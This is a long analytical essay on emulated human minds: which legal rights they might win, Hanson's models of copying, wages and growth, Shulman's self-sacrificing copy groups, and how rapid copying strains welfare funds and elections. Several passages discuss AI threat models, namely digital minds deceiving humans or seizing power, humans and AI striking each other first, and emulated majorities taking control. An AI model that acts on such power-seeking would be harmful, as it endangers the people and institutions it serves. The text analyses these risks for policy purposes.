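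The commenter's argument is stronger than Dearnaley's. An operator who can read an emulation's stored state might find a saboteur before she acts, and could replace her with an earlier version that had never considered sabotage. Dearnaley's argument works better if emulations run the power grid and nobody else knows how to, because switching them off would then hurt everyone. Even so, fear of an excluded class can lead to repression as easily as to rights. After Nat Turner's slave rebellion in 1831, Virginia's legislators debated ending slavery, decided against it and passed harsher laws.

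The other way to avoid Dearnaley's dilemma is to ban emulation. A ban could be popular, given that 69% of survey respondents wanted to ban sentient AI, though it would be less popular among dying people who could afford the procedure.

### The economic case, and its price

Some people who don't care about emulations might still want them to have the right to own property and make contracts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that digital minds with these rights would have less reason to deceive humans or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly.

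The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) use game theory to make a similar argument about AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Suppose that humans and a capable AI can each try to disable the other. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike, although both would have preferred peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue could change these incentives, because both sides would gain from continued trade and an attack would end it.

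The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Suppose an emulated engineer can do $100,000 of work a year and costs $20,000 to run. If her employer can take everything she produces, she gains nothing by working well and might keep her best ideas to herself. If the employer pays her $30,000 that nobody can confiscate, it keeps $50,000 after running costs, and she has an income to lose. Paying her is worthwhile for the employer if she would otherwise produce less than $70,000 of work.

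It is doubtful whether unpaid emulations would produce less than paid ones, since an employer could read their mental states, reset them when they became resentful, or look for copies that enjoyed working for nothing. The economic case for rights is strongest for emulations who are powerful or hard to monitor, and weakest for those who most need protection. An employer might also find it worthwhile to pay its emulations and still oppose a law that required it to.

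*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is wary of granting too many of these rights because they transfer power. Besides making a takeover easier, they could let digital minds displace humans gradually and legally. Dearnaley thinks this worry applies no less to emulations, and he considers uploading more dangerous than AI. He reasons that emulations would have the goals of ordinary people, who are not reliably good to one another. He thinks an emulation of someone like Stalin that had greatly improved its own intelligence could be a disaster for both humans and other emulations.

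Lawmakers who believed both the economic case and the warning might let an emulation own enough to pay for her computing but limit what she could own beyond that. The rich people campaigning for emulation rights would probably dislike this limit the most.

### Property without a vote

Lawmakers have often given property rights to people or organisations that could not vote. Companies, for example, can own property but can vote almost nowhere. One exception is the City of London, where businesses appoint voters for local elections and those with more staff appoint more. If the City had given each company one vote, anyone could have won an election by registering a few hundred companies. Emulations would create much the same problem if every copy could vote.

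Married women are a closer precedent in one respect, because they wanted rights for their own sake. Under the English law of coverture, a husband owned his wife's wages and most of her movable property, and she generally could not make contracts or sue on her own. Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and gave them broad control of their property in 1882. It first let some women vote in parliamentary elections in 1918, and let women vote on the same terms as men in 1928. New York passed its first married women's property act in 1848 and gave women the vote in 1917.

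Some early support for these property acts came from fathers who did not want their daughters' inheritances to go to a son-in-law or his creditors. The fathers were protecting someone they cared about and their own plans for the family fortune. A living person who expects to be emulated would have the same motives. Most of the fathers had no similar reason to want their daughters to vote.

The gap between gaining property rights and gaining the vote can also be much shorter. In 1866 Congress gave freed slaves the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade racial restrictions on voting. Southern states later stopped most Black men from voting despite the amendment.

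These precedents support the order in which the forecast expects rights to be granted better than they support its timing. They also leave out the main difficulty with emulations, which is that an emulation, unlike a wife or freed slave, could copy itself into a thousand voters. If anything, this should make lawmakers slower to give emulations the vote.

### A forecast for each right

The odds below are rough judgements about a rich democracy twenty years after the first faithful human emulation, assuming the country has not banned emulations. The scores are averages of the first answers that Lima and colleagues collected about AI and robots, on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

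| Right | Score for AI | Odds for emulations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 85% | Fair: public and expert surveys agree |
| Access to courts, at least through a representative | −0.83 | 70% | Moderate: companies and children already have it |
| Making contracts | −0.86 | 65% | Moderate: precedents and commercial interests |
| Owning property | −0.98 | 65% | Moderate: precedents, but heirs would object |
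| Freedom from forced work | −0.74 | 55% | Weak: powerful interests on both sides |
| Copying oneself without a permit | Not asked | 10% | Weak: no survey or close precedent |
| One vote per biological original | Not asked | 35% | Weak: precedents suggest a long wait |
| One vote for every copy | Not asked | 5% | Weak, but few voters would gain from it |

**Protection from cruelty.** Families would press for this, and so would emulation companies that wanted customers to trust them. Few people would openly defend torture, but laboratories and employers would ask for exemptions and might well get them. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, as well as the rats and mice that laboratories use most. A law for emulations could similarly forbid sadism while permitting painful research or Nadia's nightly reset. A well-enforced statute is therefore a good deal less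 likely than the 85% given for passing one.

**Access to courts.** Anyone doing business with an emulation would want to be able to sue her, which makes it harder to argue against letting her sue them. Operators would object because they would be the usual defendants. As a compromise, legislators could appoint a guardian to sue for her, as adults do for children. This would be a poor arrangement for a competent adult, but far better than depending on Leo.

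Hosting companies, insurers and banks would gain millions of potential customers if emulations could sign their own contracts. Companies that owned emulations would lose unpaid workers, but might find workers who could sign contracts easier to motivate. Consumer groups might worry about customers bargaining with emulations that can think much faster than humans, though that concern supports cooling-off periods more than a ban on such contracts.

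The main supporters of property rights for emulations would be people who planned to keep their money after being emulated, and the banks that held it. Heirs would oppose these rights, and finance ministries in countries that tax inheritances might too, because an owner who never dies leaves no estate to tax. A likely compromise is that an emulation could own whatever she earned after the scan but keep only part of her original's estate, perhaps enough to run her for life. Owning herself would be harder, since the scan and the software might belong to different companies. Lawmakers could require those companies to license what she needs at a fair price.

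**Freedom from forced work.** Companies that owned emulations would fight this right hardest, and their customers would benefit from the low prices. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected economic self-interest to work against civil rights for digital minds, and thought developers might train AI systems not to ask for them. Human workers would support the right because it is hard to compete with unpaid labor, but their unions might prefer to keep emulations out of their jobs altogether.

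A formal ban on forced work might not change much if an employer could restore an emulation to a moment when she had agreed to work. She would need both of the protections that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests: a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading a copy that has objected to being reloaded.

**Reproduction.** Emulations seem much more likely to need permits to copy themselves than to be free to do so. Rich emulations might want copies for company or safety, and employers would want them as staff, but nearly everyone else would have a reason to restrict copying, including other emulations, whose wages would fall. Dearnaley would forbid most of the special abilities of digital minds or attach conditions to them, such as close supervision or a loss of mental privacy. Governments today rarely limit how many children people have, and China's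 one-child policy is widely remembered as cruel, but copying an emulation might take a minute rather than the nine months of a pregnancy.

Emulations and their families would want emulations to have the right to vote, and so would any party that expected to win their support. Other parties would resist, and many voters would fear that copies could outvote everyone else. Lawmakers might accept one vote per biological original, because it would let a citizen keep a vote she already had without adding new ones. A new person, such as a reconstruction of Ruth, would have a weaker political case, even if her moral claim was as good.

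The odds of emulations being granted each of these rights could all change if most humans eventually became digital minds. A few of Caviola and Saad's experts pointed out that the distinction between human rights and digital rights might stop mattering in that case. Until then, biological voters would decide which rights emulations get.

### Could competition protect emulations?

A right is of little use to an emulation if nobody enforces it. In *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Chomanski proposes that rival agencies and countries should compete to protect emulations. He starts from an account of vulnerability in which someone is extremely vulnerable if she needs something that only one other party can provide, and that party is free to withhold it. An emulation whose host controls her computer fits this description. She becomes less vulnerable as more independent providers become available,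 or as each has less freedom to refuse her.

Chomanski tests the idea with a story about a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child who will probably have a decent life, but will carry a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill him at the press of a button. Accepting would be permissible if everyone always acted justly, but not if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on whether institutions give Balthasar a selfish reason to behave well.

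Chomanski trusts government inspectors no more than Balthasar, but he considers the reply from republican political theory that citizens can hold officials to account by contesting their decisions. He doubts that voters would take the trouble, since most know little about policies that affect them directly. Rival protection agencies would have a better motive to watch, because every mistreated emulation would be a potential customer. They might even monitor energy use to find secret laboratories.

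Chomanski is right that officials need oversight. His evidence about child protection and research ethics boards gives some reason to doubt central regulators, but it includes no comparison with competing regulators, and nobody has tested whether children would be safer if they could hire their own protectors.

His proposal also depends on rights that competition cannot supply. Besides an income and the right to sign contracts, an emulation needs to be able to leave. Unlike a human who leaves a bad employer and takes her body with her, an emulation moves when a new host starts a copy from her stored state. She has fully escaped only if the old host deletes its own copy. If it secretly keeps one, an emulation with all her memories is still there, and the agency has a second client who cannot contact it. Someone with authority over both hosts therefore has to check that the old copy has been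 deleted.

Competition between countries could strengthen or weaken emulations' rights, depending on who chooses where they run. When Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, some supporters hoped to attract settlers, who could decide for themselves whether to come. Merchant crews, however, don't choose their ship's flag. The owners can register ships in countries such as Panama or Liberia, often to save on taxes and wages. Emulations could move between countries faster than any settler if they were free to choose, but if employers decided where to put the servers, countries would compete to attract employers instead.

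Chomanski raises this danger himself in a footnote. He imagines jurisdictions narrowing their definition of abuse to attract research, and says he is not sure how to solve the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar risk, that countries without legal protections for digital beings could overtake those that have them. A treaty setting minimum standards would help, but it would restore some of the central authority Chomanski wanted to avoid.

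The two approaches can be combined. A central authority could forbid torture, guarantee every emulation the right to leave, and check that former hosts deleted what she left behind. Agencies and countries could then compete to offer more than this minimum. Marta's emulation would probably do well, since she has a profession and knows how to read a contract, but Nadia would still need someone to tell her each morning that she was allowed to leave.

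## How fast could emulations multiply and acquire wealth?

Lawmakers would restrict copying and voting mainly for fear that emulations might soon outnumber and outspend everyone else. Whether that could happen depends on how long copying stays profitable and who receives the profits. The economist Robin Hanson has written about both questions since 1994, and much of the later debate starts from his model.

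### Why copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no special wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would have to start without the original's job, spouse or possessions. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Unlike a child, the copy could start work the day she was made. She could even start in debt, since a lender could buy her hardware and take repayments from her wages.

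The lawyer has the same reason to agree to each further copy, although the copies compete with one another for clients. Copying stops only when the wage falls to the lowest income that some competent emulated lawyer will accept for a copy. A handful of lawyers willing to accept that income would be enough to bring the wage down to it, because each can be copied to fill any number of jobs. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the previous lawyers would have lost their work.

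To see what this could mean for humans, suppose accountants earn $60,000 a year, an emulated accountant costs $10,000 a year to run, and a human needs at least $20,000 a year to live.

| Wage | Left for an emulation after running costs | Left for a human after subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 short |
| $10,000 | Nothing | $10,000 short |

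Another copy earns more than she costs at every wage in the table except the last. At wages between $10,000 and $20,000, an emulation can still support herself but a human without other income can't. Wages would stop falling at a slightly higher level if even the least demanding emulation insisted on some comforts. Hanson expects competition to remove most comforts that don't make anyone more productive, because emulations who can do without them can afford more copies.

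In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities once technicians have scanned about 1,000 people whose emulations compete for jobs and have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. With the invented figures, wages could be anywhere from $10,000 to $40,000. A human could live on the upper half of that range but not on the bottom third.

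A passage from the book, reprinted in a post on Econlib, explicitly assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. The second assumption is doubtful at first. Hanson's 1994 article noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, much as a software company sets a price well above the cost of one more download. If the best accountants all belonged to one family, it could hold the wage at $40,000 until another family learned accounting and undercut it.

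Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. Emulations would also need time to learn most jobs from colleagues, and while most of those colleagues were still human, an emulation who thought a hundred times faster would spend most of her day waiting for them.

### From 1,000 emulations to 16.8 billion

If 1,000 emulations doubled every month, there would be about 4.1 million after a year and 16.8 billion after two. These figures assume uninterrupted doubling, which several things would probably stop.

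The first problem is chip production. In the last month of the second year, factories would have to build computers for 8.4 billion new emulations, as many as already existed. Even if the chip industry had met the previous month's demand, it would have to double its output again, and new chip factories take years to build.

Energy is another limit. If each emulation used one kilowatt, 16.8 billion of them would need nearly five times the electricity that the world now generates. Even if better hardware cut that to 100 watts each, they would need about half of the present supply, and one more month of doubling would bring that to nearly all of it.

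Demand might run out before either. Suppose a country spends $60 billion a year on accountants, enough for a million at $60,000 each. If an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, the same budget could support six million. A thousand emulations doubling monthly would pass that number in the thirteenth month. After that, an accountant's wage would no longer cover the cost of running another copy. The copies could retrain, and Hanson expects lenders to fund retraining wherever a profession's wages are still high. But at $10,000 each, 16.8 billion emulations would cost $168 trillion a year to run, more than the world economy now produces. The population could get that large only if the economy grew enormously or running costs fell a lot.

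### How fast the economy could grow

Hanson thinks the economy would grow enormously. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he modified a standard growth model so that machines could replace workers as well as help them. The machines could be emulations or any other software that does a human's job. Output depends on the general level of technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, such as factories and roads. With his example figures, a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.25%, compared with 0.02% for computers and 0.5% for other capital.

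While only humans can supply labour, the model's steady growth rate is:

(a + 0.25h + 0.02c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so c is about 35%. The result is 4.3% a year, close to what economists were used to.

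Once machines can do any job and cost less than a human, investors buy labour in the same way as they buy computers, so labour's 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(a + 0.27c) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

The fraction now gives a growth rate of 45% a year, so the economy doubles about every 18 months. The top of the fraction grows because a quarter of the economy's needs now depends on the falling price of hardware instead of slow human births. The bottom shrinks because the economy can make more of what it needs from its own output. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

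The model assumes that factories build machines instantly and that nothing wears out. Hanson still calls his estimate conservative, because he does not let technology improve faster as the economy grows. The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years, the same formula would give growth of about 25% a year. The result also depends on whether people still want some services from humans. If they did, and those jobs kept a weight of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months and human wages could rise with it.

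Even at 45%, growth would be far slower than monthly doubling. The number of machine workers in the model grows at the economy's rate plus the rate at which wages fall, so it doubles about every ten months. At that pace 1,000 emulations would become roughly 4,900 in two years. (This rate applies once machines already do most of the work. The first few thousand could multiply much faster, because they would be filling jobs that humans hold now.)

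*The Age of Em* makes a much bolder assumption, that the economy doubles every month. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, says this would make the emulation economy thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one within two years. Hanson gives two reasons for assuming monthly doubling. First, some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took ten times as long, such a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Second, farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies grew much faster still. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month.

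The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2016), calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, natural resources and suitable sites, and that humans would have to do anything emulations did badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. That seems too pessimistic if they could do nearly every job, but he is right to doubt the two arguments. A printer that makes half of its parts is not evidence that a machine can make the difficult half, which probably includes the chips. The historical argument relies on only two earlier jumps, and Hanson's record with it is poor. His 2001 article cited a median projection from the same kind of trend that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. It now grows at about 3% a year, so it doubles in a little over twenty years.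 Hanson did say that the projection was very uncertain, and its failure is evidence against the trend, not the growth model.

### Who would keep the gains?

When the first emulated accountant starts work at $60,000 a year, she brings in $50,000 more than she costs to run. She keeps that surplus if she owns herself and has no debts. If a firm owns her scan, as Nadia's employer does, the firm keeps it. If she borrowed to get started, part of it goes to the lender, though competition between lenders should limit that part to ordinary interest.

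As copies multiply and the wage falls, all three lose most of that $50,000 to their clients, who now pay a sixth as much for their accounts. An owner who collects a wage of $10,000 and spends $10,000 on running costs makes nothing, so Hanson expects low wages to remove most of the profit from owning emulations. The loss of that profit would not help Nadia much, because she would have nothing left over even if she were free. Her employer would therefore profit most from not paying her during the first few years, when legislators would be deciding whether it had to. Hanson (1998) told a correspondent on a mailing list that his growth results would be the same whether or not the machines were slaves. That is true of total growth, but ownership would decide who got rich in those early years.

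Whoever owns the hardware could do better than any of them. If factories can't build computers fast enough, emulations have to bid against each other for existing ones, so running costs rise as wages fall. Wages and running costs might meet at $25,000, with $15,000 of every emulation's wage going to people who owned computers before demand surged. More factories would eventually bring hardware prices down again, and the profits would move to whatever remained scarce. Shulman and Bostrom expect that to be natural resources, which suggests that owners of land, minerals and energy would gain most in the long run.

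Many of these owners would be human. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that all humans would have to retire, but that humans as a group would be rich and quickly get richer. A retired couple with shares in a power company would probably do very well, but a 30-year-old with a trade and no savings would have lost his only valuable asset, his ability to earn wages. In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify, for instance by trading a share of their future wages for other assets. The 30-year-old would have to do that before investors expected emulations to arrive.

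### A rich population and a large one

A large population of emulations need not be rich. Suppose 10,000 emulations own $10 million each, while another 10 billion own $10 each. Each group owns $100 billion in total. If each member of the larger group earns $10,000 a year, the group earns $100 trillion, but it spends all of that on staying alive. *The Age of Em* suggests that about half would go to renting hardware and half to energy and cooling. If these costs rose by 1%, each member of the larger group would need another $100 a year and have only $10 saved, while members of the smaller group could easily cover the increase.

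Hanson thinks this kind of poverty would be milder than human poverty. Poor emulations need not feel hunger, illness or exhaustion, and they could spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. Caplan asks why an owner would not threaten them with hunger and pain to make them work harder. Hanson answers that employers in advanced economies rarely find pain useful, but Caplan points out that workers in those economies can quit. Hanson's milder poverty therefore depends on the right to leave, which emulations would not automatically have.

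A large population would give emulations power mainly if each of them had a vote. To buy land, fund campaigns or outbid humans for electricity, they would need savings, which workers on subsistence wages can't accumulate. Their wealth would have to come from the few emulations who earned high wages early on, from families of copies that kept their prices up, or from rich people who had themselves emulated and were able to keep their money.

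### How ownership could shift

Suppose the world starts with $100 trillion of capital, of which humans own 90% and emulations own 10%. After spending, humans' holdings grow by 5% a year and emulations' by 20%. Their holdings would then develop as follows.

| Years | Humans own | Emulations own | Emulations' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 trillion | $10 trillion | 10% |
| 5 | $115 trillion | $25 trillion | 18% |
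| 10 | $147 trillion | $62 trillion | 30% |
| 16.5 | $201 trillion | $201 trillion | 50% |
| 25 | $305 trillion | $954 trillion | 76% |

The two holdings are equal when 90 × 1.05ᵗ = 10 × 1.20ᵗ, which happens after about 16.5 years. By then the humans own more than twice as much as when they started, and nobody has taken anything from them, but their share of the combined wealth has fallen from 90% to 50%. That may not trouble someone who wants a comfortable retirement, but it matters for anything in limited supply, such as land near a city, where the price depends on what other bidders can pay.

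Emulations and humans can buy the same shares and earn the same return, so if emulations' wealth grows 20% a year while humans' grows 5%, the difference has to come mostly from saving. If capital returns 20% a year, humans in this example spend three-quarters of their returns and emulations reinvest all of theirs. Humans who also reinvested everything would keep their 90% share indefinitely. In his 2001 model, Hanson says that human incomes can rise rapidly if humans keep a constant fraction of capital. To do that, they would have to keep reinvesting for decades even though they could afford to spend more.

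Fast emulations might be worse savers than humans. At a hundred times human speed, a return of 20% a year is less than 0.2% per subjective year. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast emulations, which would make investing less attractive to anyone with ordinary human patience. But he also expects selection to favor more patient emulations. An emulation who reinvests her returns can eventually pay for thousands of copies who share her habits, while one who spends them has no money for copies. Emulations who copy themselves too eagerly also lose out, because they spread their money over copies that don't earn it back. Over many rounds of copying, most of the wealth should end up with families that care a great deal about long-term returns. This prediction is reasonable for families that can copy freely, but we can infer little from it about a country where copying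 needs a permit.

Caplan thinks humans in Hanson's world would be a ruling class, and that people who own 90% of the world's assets can't sensibly be called marginal. He is right about the first few years in the table. After 25 years, humans own 24%, and his description fits only if they have saved as carefully as the emulations.

### Groups that sacrifice their members

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for colonies of social insects.

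Emulations' first advantage over human workers is that they could avoid fatigue. A human accountant gets tired and bored, and does no work while asleep. A group could save an emulated accountant's state at her sharpest moment of the month, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. If the task required reading a client's file, the group could save a new state after the reading and start more copies from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. An emulation who wanted to go on living would try to avoid such a job.

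When wages are close to running costs, even a modest advantage is enough to drive out competitors. If the group gets twice as much work from each computer, it can do a job for $5,000 that an ordinary emulation must charge $10,000 for. The group can then outbid her for hardware, and if she lives on her wages, she can no longer afford to run.

Groups could also improve faster by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best one as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Because the members want the same things, the group could limit its own copying to avoid ruining its wages, without needing a court to enforce the limit.

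Shulman thinks there are already people who would accept the deletion of their copies. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters in survival might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others would accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. A few such people would be enough, because each could be copied many times.

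Shulman then extends the argument to countries. A country that banned such groups might fall behind one that allowed them, disastrously so if economies doubled every few weeks. A country made up of such groups might also be more willing to start a war that would kill 90% of its inhabitants, since it could replace them afterwards. His main exception is a system of global governance strong enough to control the competition. He adds that the groups could help create one, because joint teams of inspectors who never changed their minds could enforce a treaty between countries that distrusted each other.

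In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that a group that maintains shared values by repeatedly returning to a single template gives up much of its capacity to innovate. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He also thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that her copy would start with certain resources and end when the copy could no longer support herself financially.

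Hanson and Shulman disagree less about daily work than this suggests. *The Age of Em* also predicts that copies who last a few hours and then end or retire will do most of the work. However, Hanson's contracts have the same problem as Nadia's, because a copy may have changed her mind by the time her money runs out. Employers would prefer people who never object, so contracts would produce some of the selection that Shulman describes. Hanson accepts that some selection would occur, but much less than is needed to produce real devotion to a group.

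Shulman's argument is good for teams and companies, where tasks are short and the same training suits everyone. It is much weaker for whole countries, because it needs economies that double in weeks and because the copies would be spread across thousands of different jobs.

### Few volunteers, legal limits and rival AI

Only a few people might be both excellent workers and willing to live as emulations at subsistence. Hanson replies that a few are enough, and in 1994 he imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen people filling almost every kind of job. His reply explains how emulations could become numerous better than it explains why wages would fall. If only one good accountant had agreed to a scan, she or the scan's owner could keep the wage at $50,000 by limiting the copies, and most human accountants would keep their jobs.

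Caplan suspects that employers would choose to emulate the most compliant people available, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. These emulations might become very numerous without becoming rich, because they would be content to let their employers keep the profits. Caplan thinks they would pose no serious threat to humans, but their owners might, since a few companies would control most of the world's workers.

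Governments could also limit copying by law. Hanson argued in 1994 that, without a worldwide agreement, a ban would only delay the change until some country allowed copying. He argued that the change would then be more sudden, because hardware would be cheaper.

AI is a more serious problem for Hanson's forecast, because it may do the same work more cheaply before any human emulation exists. He has been open about this since his first article, *If Uploads Come First*, which says that the era of emulations would end once human-level AI became competitive. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers.

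That assumption now looks unlikely to hold. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. The median neuroscientist surveyed in 2024 did not expect a human emulation until around 2125. Progress in AI may bring that date forward, since software already does much of the neuron tracing, but AI would become more capable first.

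Shiller's figures don't directly measure competition for jobs. He counts systems as digital minds by what people can observe of them, whether or not they feel anything, so an AI that replaced an accountant but had no personality would not count. In his median case, most digital minds are companions, personal assistants and game characters. Replacements for office workers make up a large share only in less likely scenarios with very high numbers. He also expects the number of digital minds to depend mostly on how many people want them and feel comfortable with them, and only rarely on a shortage of computing power. This applies to emulations too, and is another reason to doubt that they would keep doubling simply because someone could build the hardware.

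If an AI system could do an accountant's work for $2,000 a year, the wage for that work would fall towards $2,000. An emulation who cost $10,000 a year to run could not cover her costs at that wage, just as a human who needs $20,000 could not, and no lender would pay for a copy of her. Her running costs might even rise, because if her computer could earn $30,000 a year running AI systems, its owner would charge her $30,000 to use it. Hanson's model of growth and wages could still be roughly right, since its equations don't depend on what kind of machine does the work, but the billions of workers would be AI systems rather than emulations.

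A few emulations might still find work. People might pay to hear a particular singer or to keep their old doctor, and some clients might accept an emulation but no other machine. The rest would have to live on savings, so their number would depend on how many people could afford to be emulated. At a 5% annual return, it takes $200,000 to cover running costs of $10,000 a year indefinitely, and $600,000 to cover $30,000 a year. At the higher cost, Marta's $900,000 could support one emulation of her but not two.

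## How would rapid copying affect welfare payments, elections and human property?

Emulations who could not live on their wages would need savings or help from a government. Most rich countries promise help to residents who fall below some minimum, give each adult citizen a vote, and protect property regardless of who owns it. They can keep these promises partly because humans take about twenty years to produce a new adult, and all three would be harder to keep if the population could double in a month.

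### Welfare payments

Shulman and Bostrom start from the common proposal that governments should tax the gains from advanced AI and pay everyone a basic income to make up for lost jobs. Suppose the payments total $10 trillion a year. Divided among 8 billion humans, that is $1,250 each, or $3.42 a day, slightly more than the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. If 72 billion emulations are entitled to equal shares, everyone gets $125, or 34 cents a day. A human would starve on that, though an emulation with very low running costs might manage.

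A bigger fund would not help for long. If running costs fell to $100 a year, a copy could live on a stipend of $125 without working. People could keep making copies until 100 billion recipients shared the fund and the stipend had fallen to $100. Doubling the fund would double the stipend at first, but it would fall back to $100 once there were 200 billion recipients. Shulman and Bostrom therefore call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable".

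If running costs were higher, employers would capture much of the value of the state payment. A copy who costs $10,000 a year to run and receives $1,250 from the state can afford to work for $8,750. Competition between copies would push wages down towards that figure, so the fund would in effect pay part of the wage bill of employers who hire them.

Humans could exhaust a fund in the same way, but much more slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, a population would take about a generation and a half to grow tenfold, while emulations doubling every month would take less than four months. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas for humans alone the problem would arise only in the very long run.

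Paying people according to how much they benefit could be even worse for humans than paying everyone equally. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the money would go to whoever was cheapest to keep alive, and that a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. This assumes that a human costs 365 times as much to support. If a human needs $20,000 a year and an emulation needs $10,000, the money that supports a human for one day would support an emulation for only two. Humans would therefore lose little at first, but much more as hardware improved.

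Unlike humans, emulations can also cut their living costs by running more slowly. If computing costs fall in proportion to speed, an emulation who needs $10,000 a year at human speed could survive on $125 at one-eightieth of that speed. She would experience less than five days a year but lose none of her subjective lifespan. In an emergency, this is a good reason to prioritise guaranteeing survival over making equal payments, but as a permanent arrangement it would be cruel to anyone with children living at human speed.

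A government could avoid these problems by paying only humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that states are already more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. One possible defence is that digital minds may be very unlike humans, but they accept that this does not apply to emulations. Favouring one's own community would not exclude emulations either, because an emulated doctor who has treated the same town for thirty years belongs to it more than a human stranger on another continent does.

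A charge on copying would be easier to defend, such as the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for prospective parents. At a 5% return, a $25,000 bond would pay $1,250 a year indefinitely, so a copy who came with one would take nothing from anyone else's stipend. But if she lost her job, that income would not cover her running costs of $10,000 a year, which would require a bond of $200,000. Even the smaller bond would slow copying considerably, since 72 billion such bonds would total $1,800 trillion, several times the world's private wealth.

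Bonds would allow only the rich to make copies. An emulated accountant on subsistence wages could never save $200,000 to copy herself for companionship, but her employer could easily raise the money to copy her for profit. Hanson preferred to tax emulations and copies and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He conceded in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A bond is fairer in that respect, because the money stays with the copy.

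Shulman and Bostrom's other suggestion is a quota. If the fund grew by 4% a year, a government could issue permits for 320 million new recipients in the first year without cutting anyone's $1,250. It would then have to decide who got them. Large employers would probably win most of the permits at an auction, while a lottery would give some to people who had no use for a copy. If everyone got an equal fraction of a permit and could sell it, people who never copied themselves could at least share in the profits of those who did.

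Neither bonds nor quotas settle what to do about copies made illegally. Suppose a smuggler makes 10,000 copies without posting a bond and then goes bankrupt. The copies have broken no law and need computing time immediately. If the government supports them, other smugglers will expect it to support theirs, but if it refuses, 10,000 people will die. Running the copies slowly while a court pursued the smuggler's assets would be cheaper than running them at full speed, and much kinder than deleting them.

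Shulman and Bostrom judge whether such rules are fair by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves, the same test they use for shared votes. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one baby every five minutes, a household could have 105,000 children a year. They think human societies would then restrict reproduction, because a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system.

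Their test separates objections to fast reproduction from objections to emulations. It supports requiring a bond from anyone who makes a copy, but not denying a stipend to an emulated widow who has never copied herself. However, the people who vote for the limit in the garden example also have to obey it, whereas biological humans would give up nothing by restricting copying. The restrictions would be easier to justify if emulations had a say in them, which is a reason to let emulations vote.

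### Elections

Making a person's copies share one vote would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but emulations could become a majority even without copying. Suppose a country has 60 million living adults, of whom 600,000 die each year, and each becomes a single emulation who keeps her vote. After a century, the country would have as many emulated voters as living ones. If copies made for work also gained full votes after a waiting period, emulations would outnumber humans sooner.

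An emulated majority could harm humans without being hostile to them. Suppose 8 billion humans own $90 trillion and 72 billion emulations own $10 trillion, and voters approve a 5% annual wealth tax, with the proceeds shared equally.

| | Average wealth | Tax | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $11,250 | $562.50 | $62.50 | Loses $500 |
| Emulation | $139 | $7 | $62.50 | Gains about $56 |

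Roughly nine voters in ten would gain, and nobody would have copied herself to win the vote. Many democracies already redistribute more than this. But the same majority could raise the rate to 10% the following year, or abolish private ownership of land. Shulman and Bostrom say that democratic principles would give that majority control of both transfer payments and the system of property rights.

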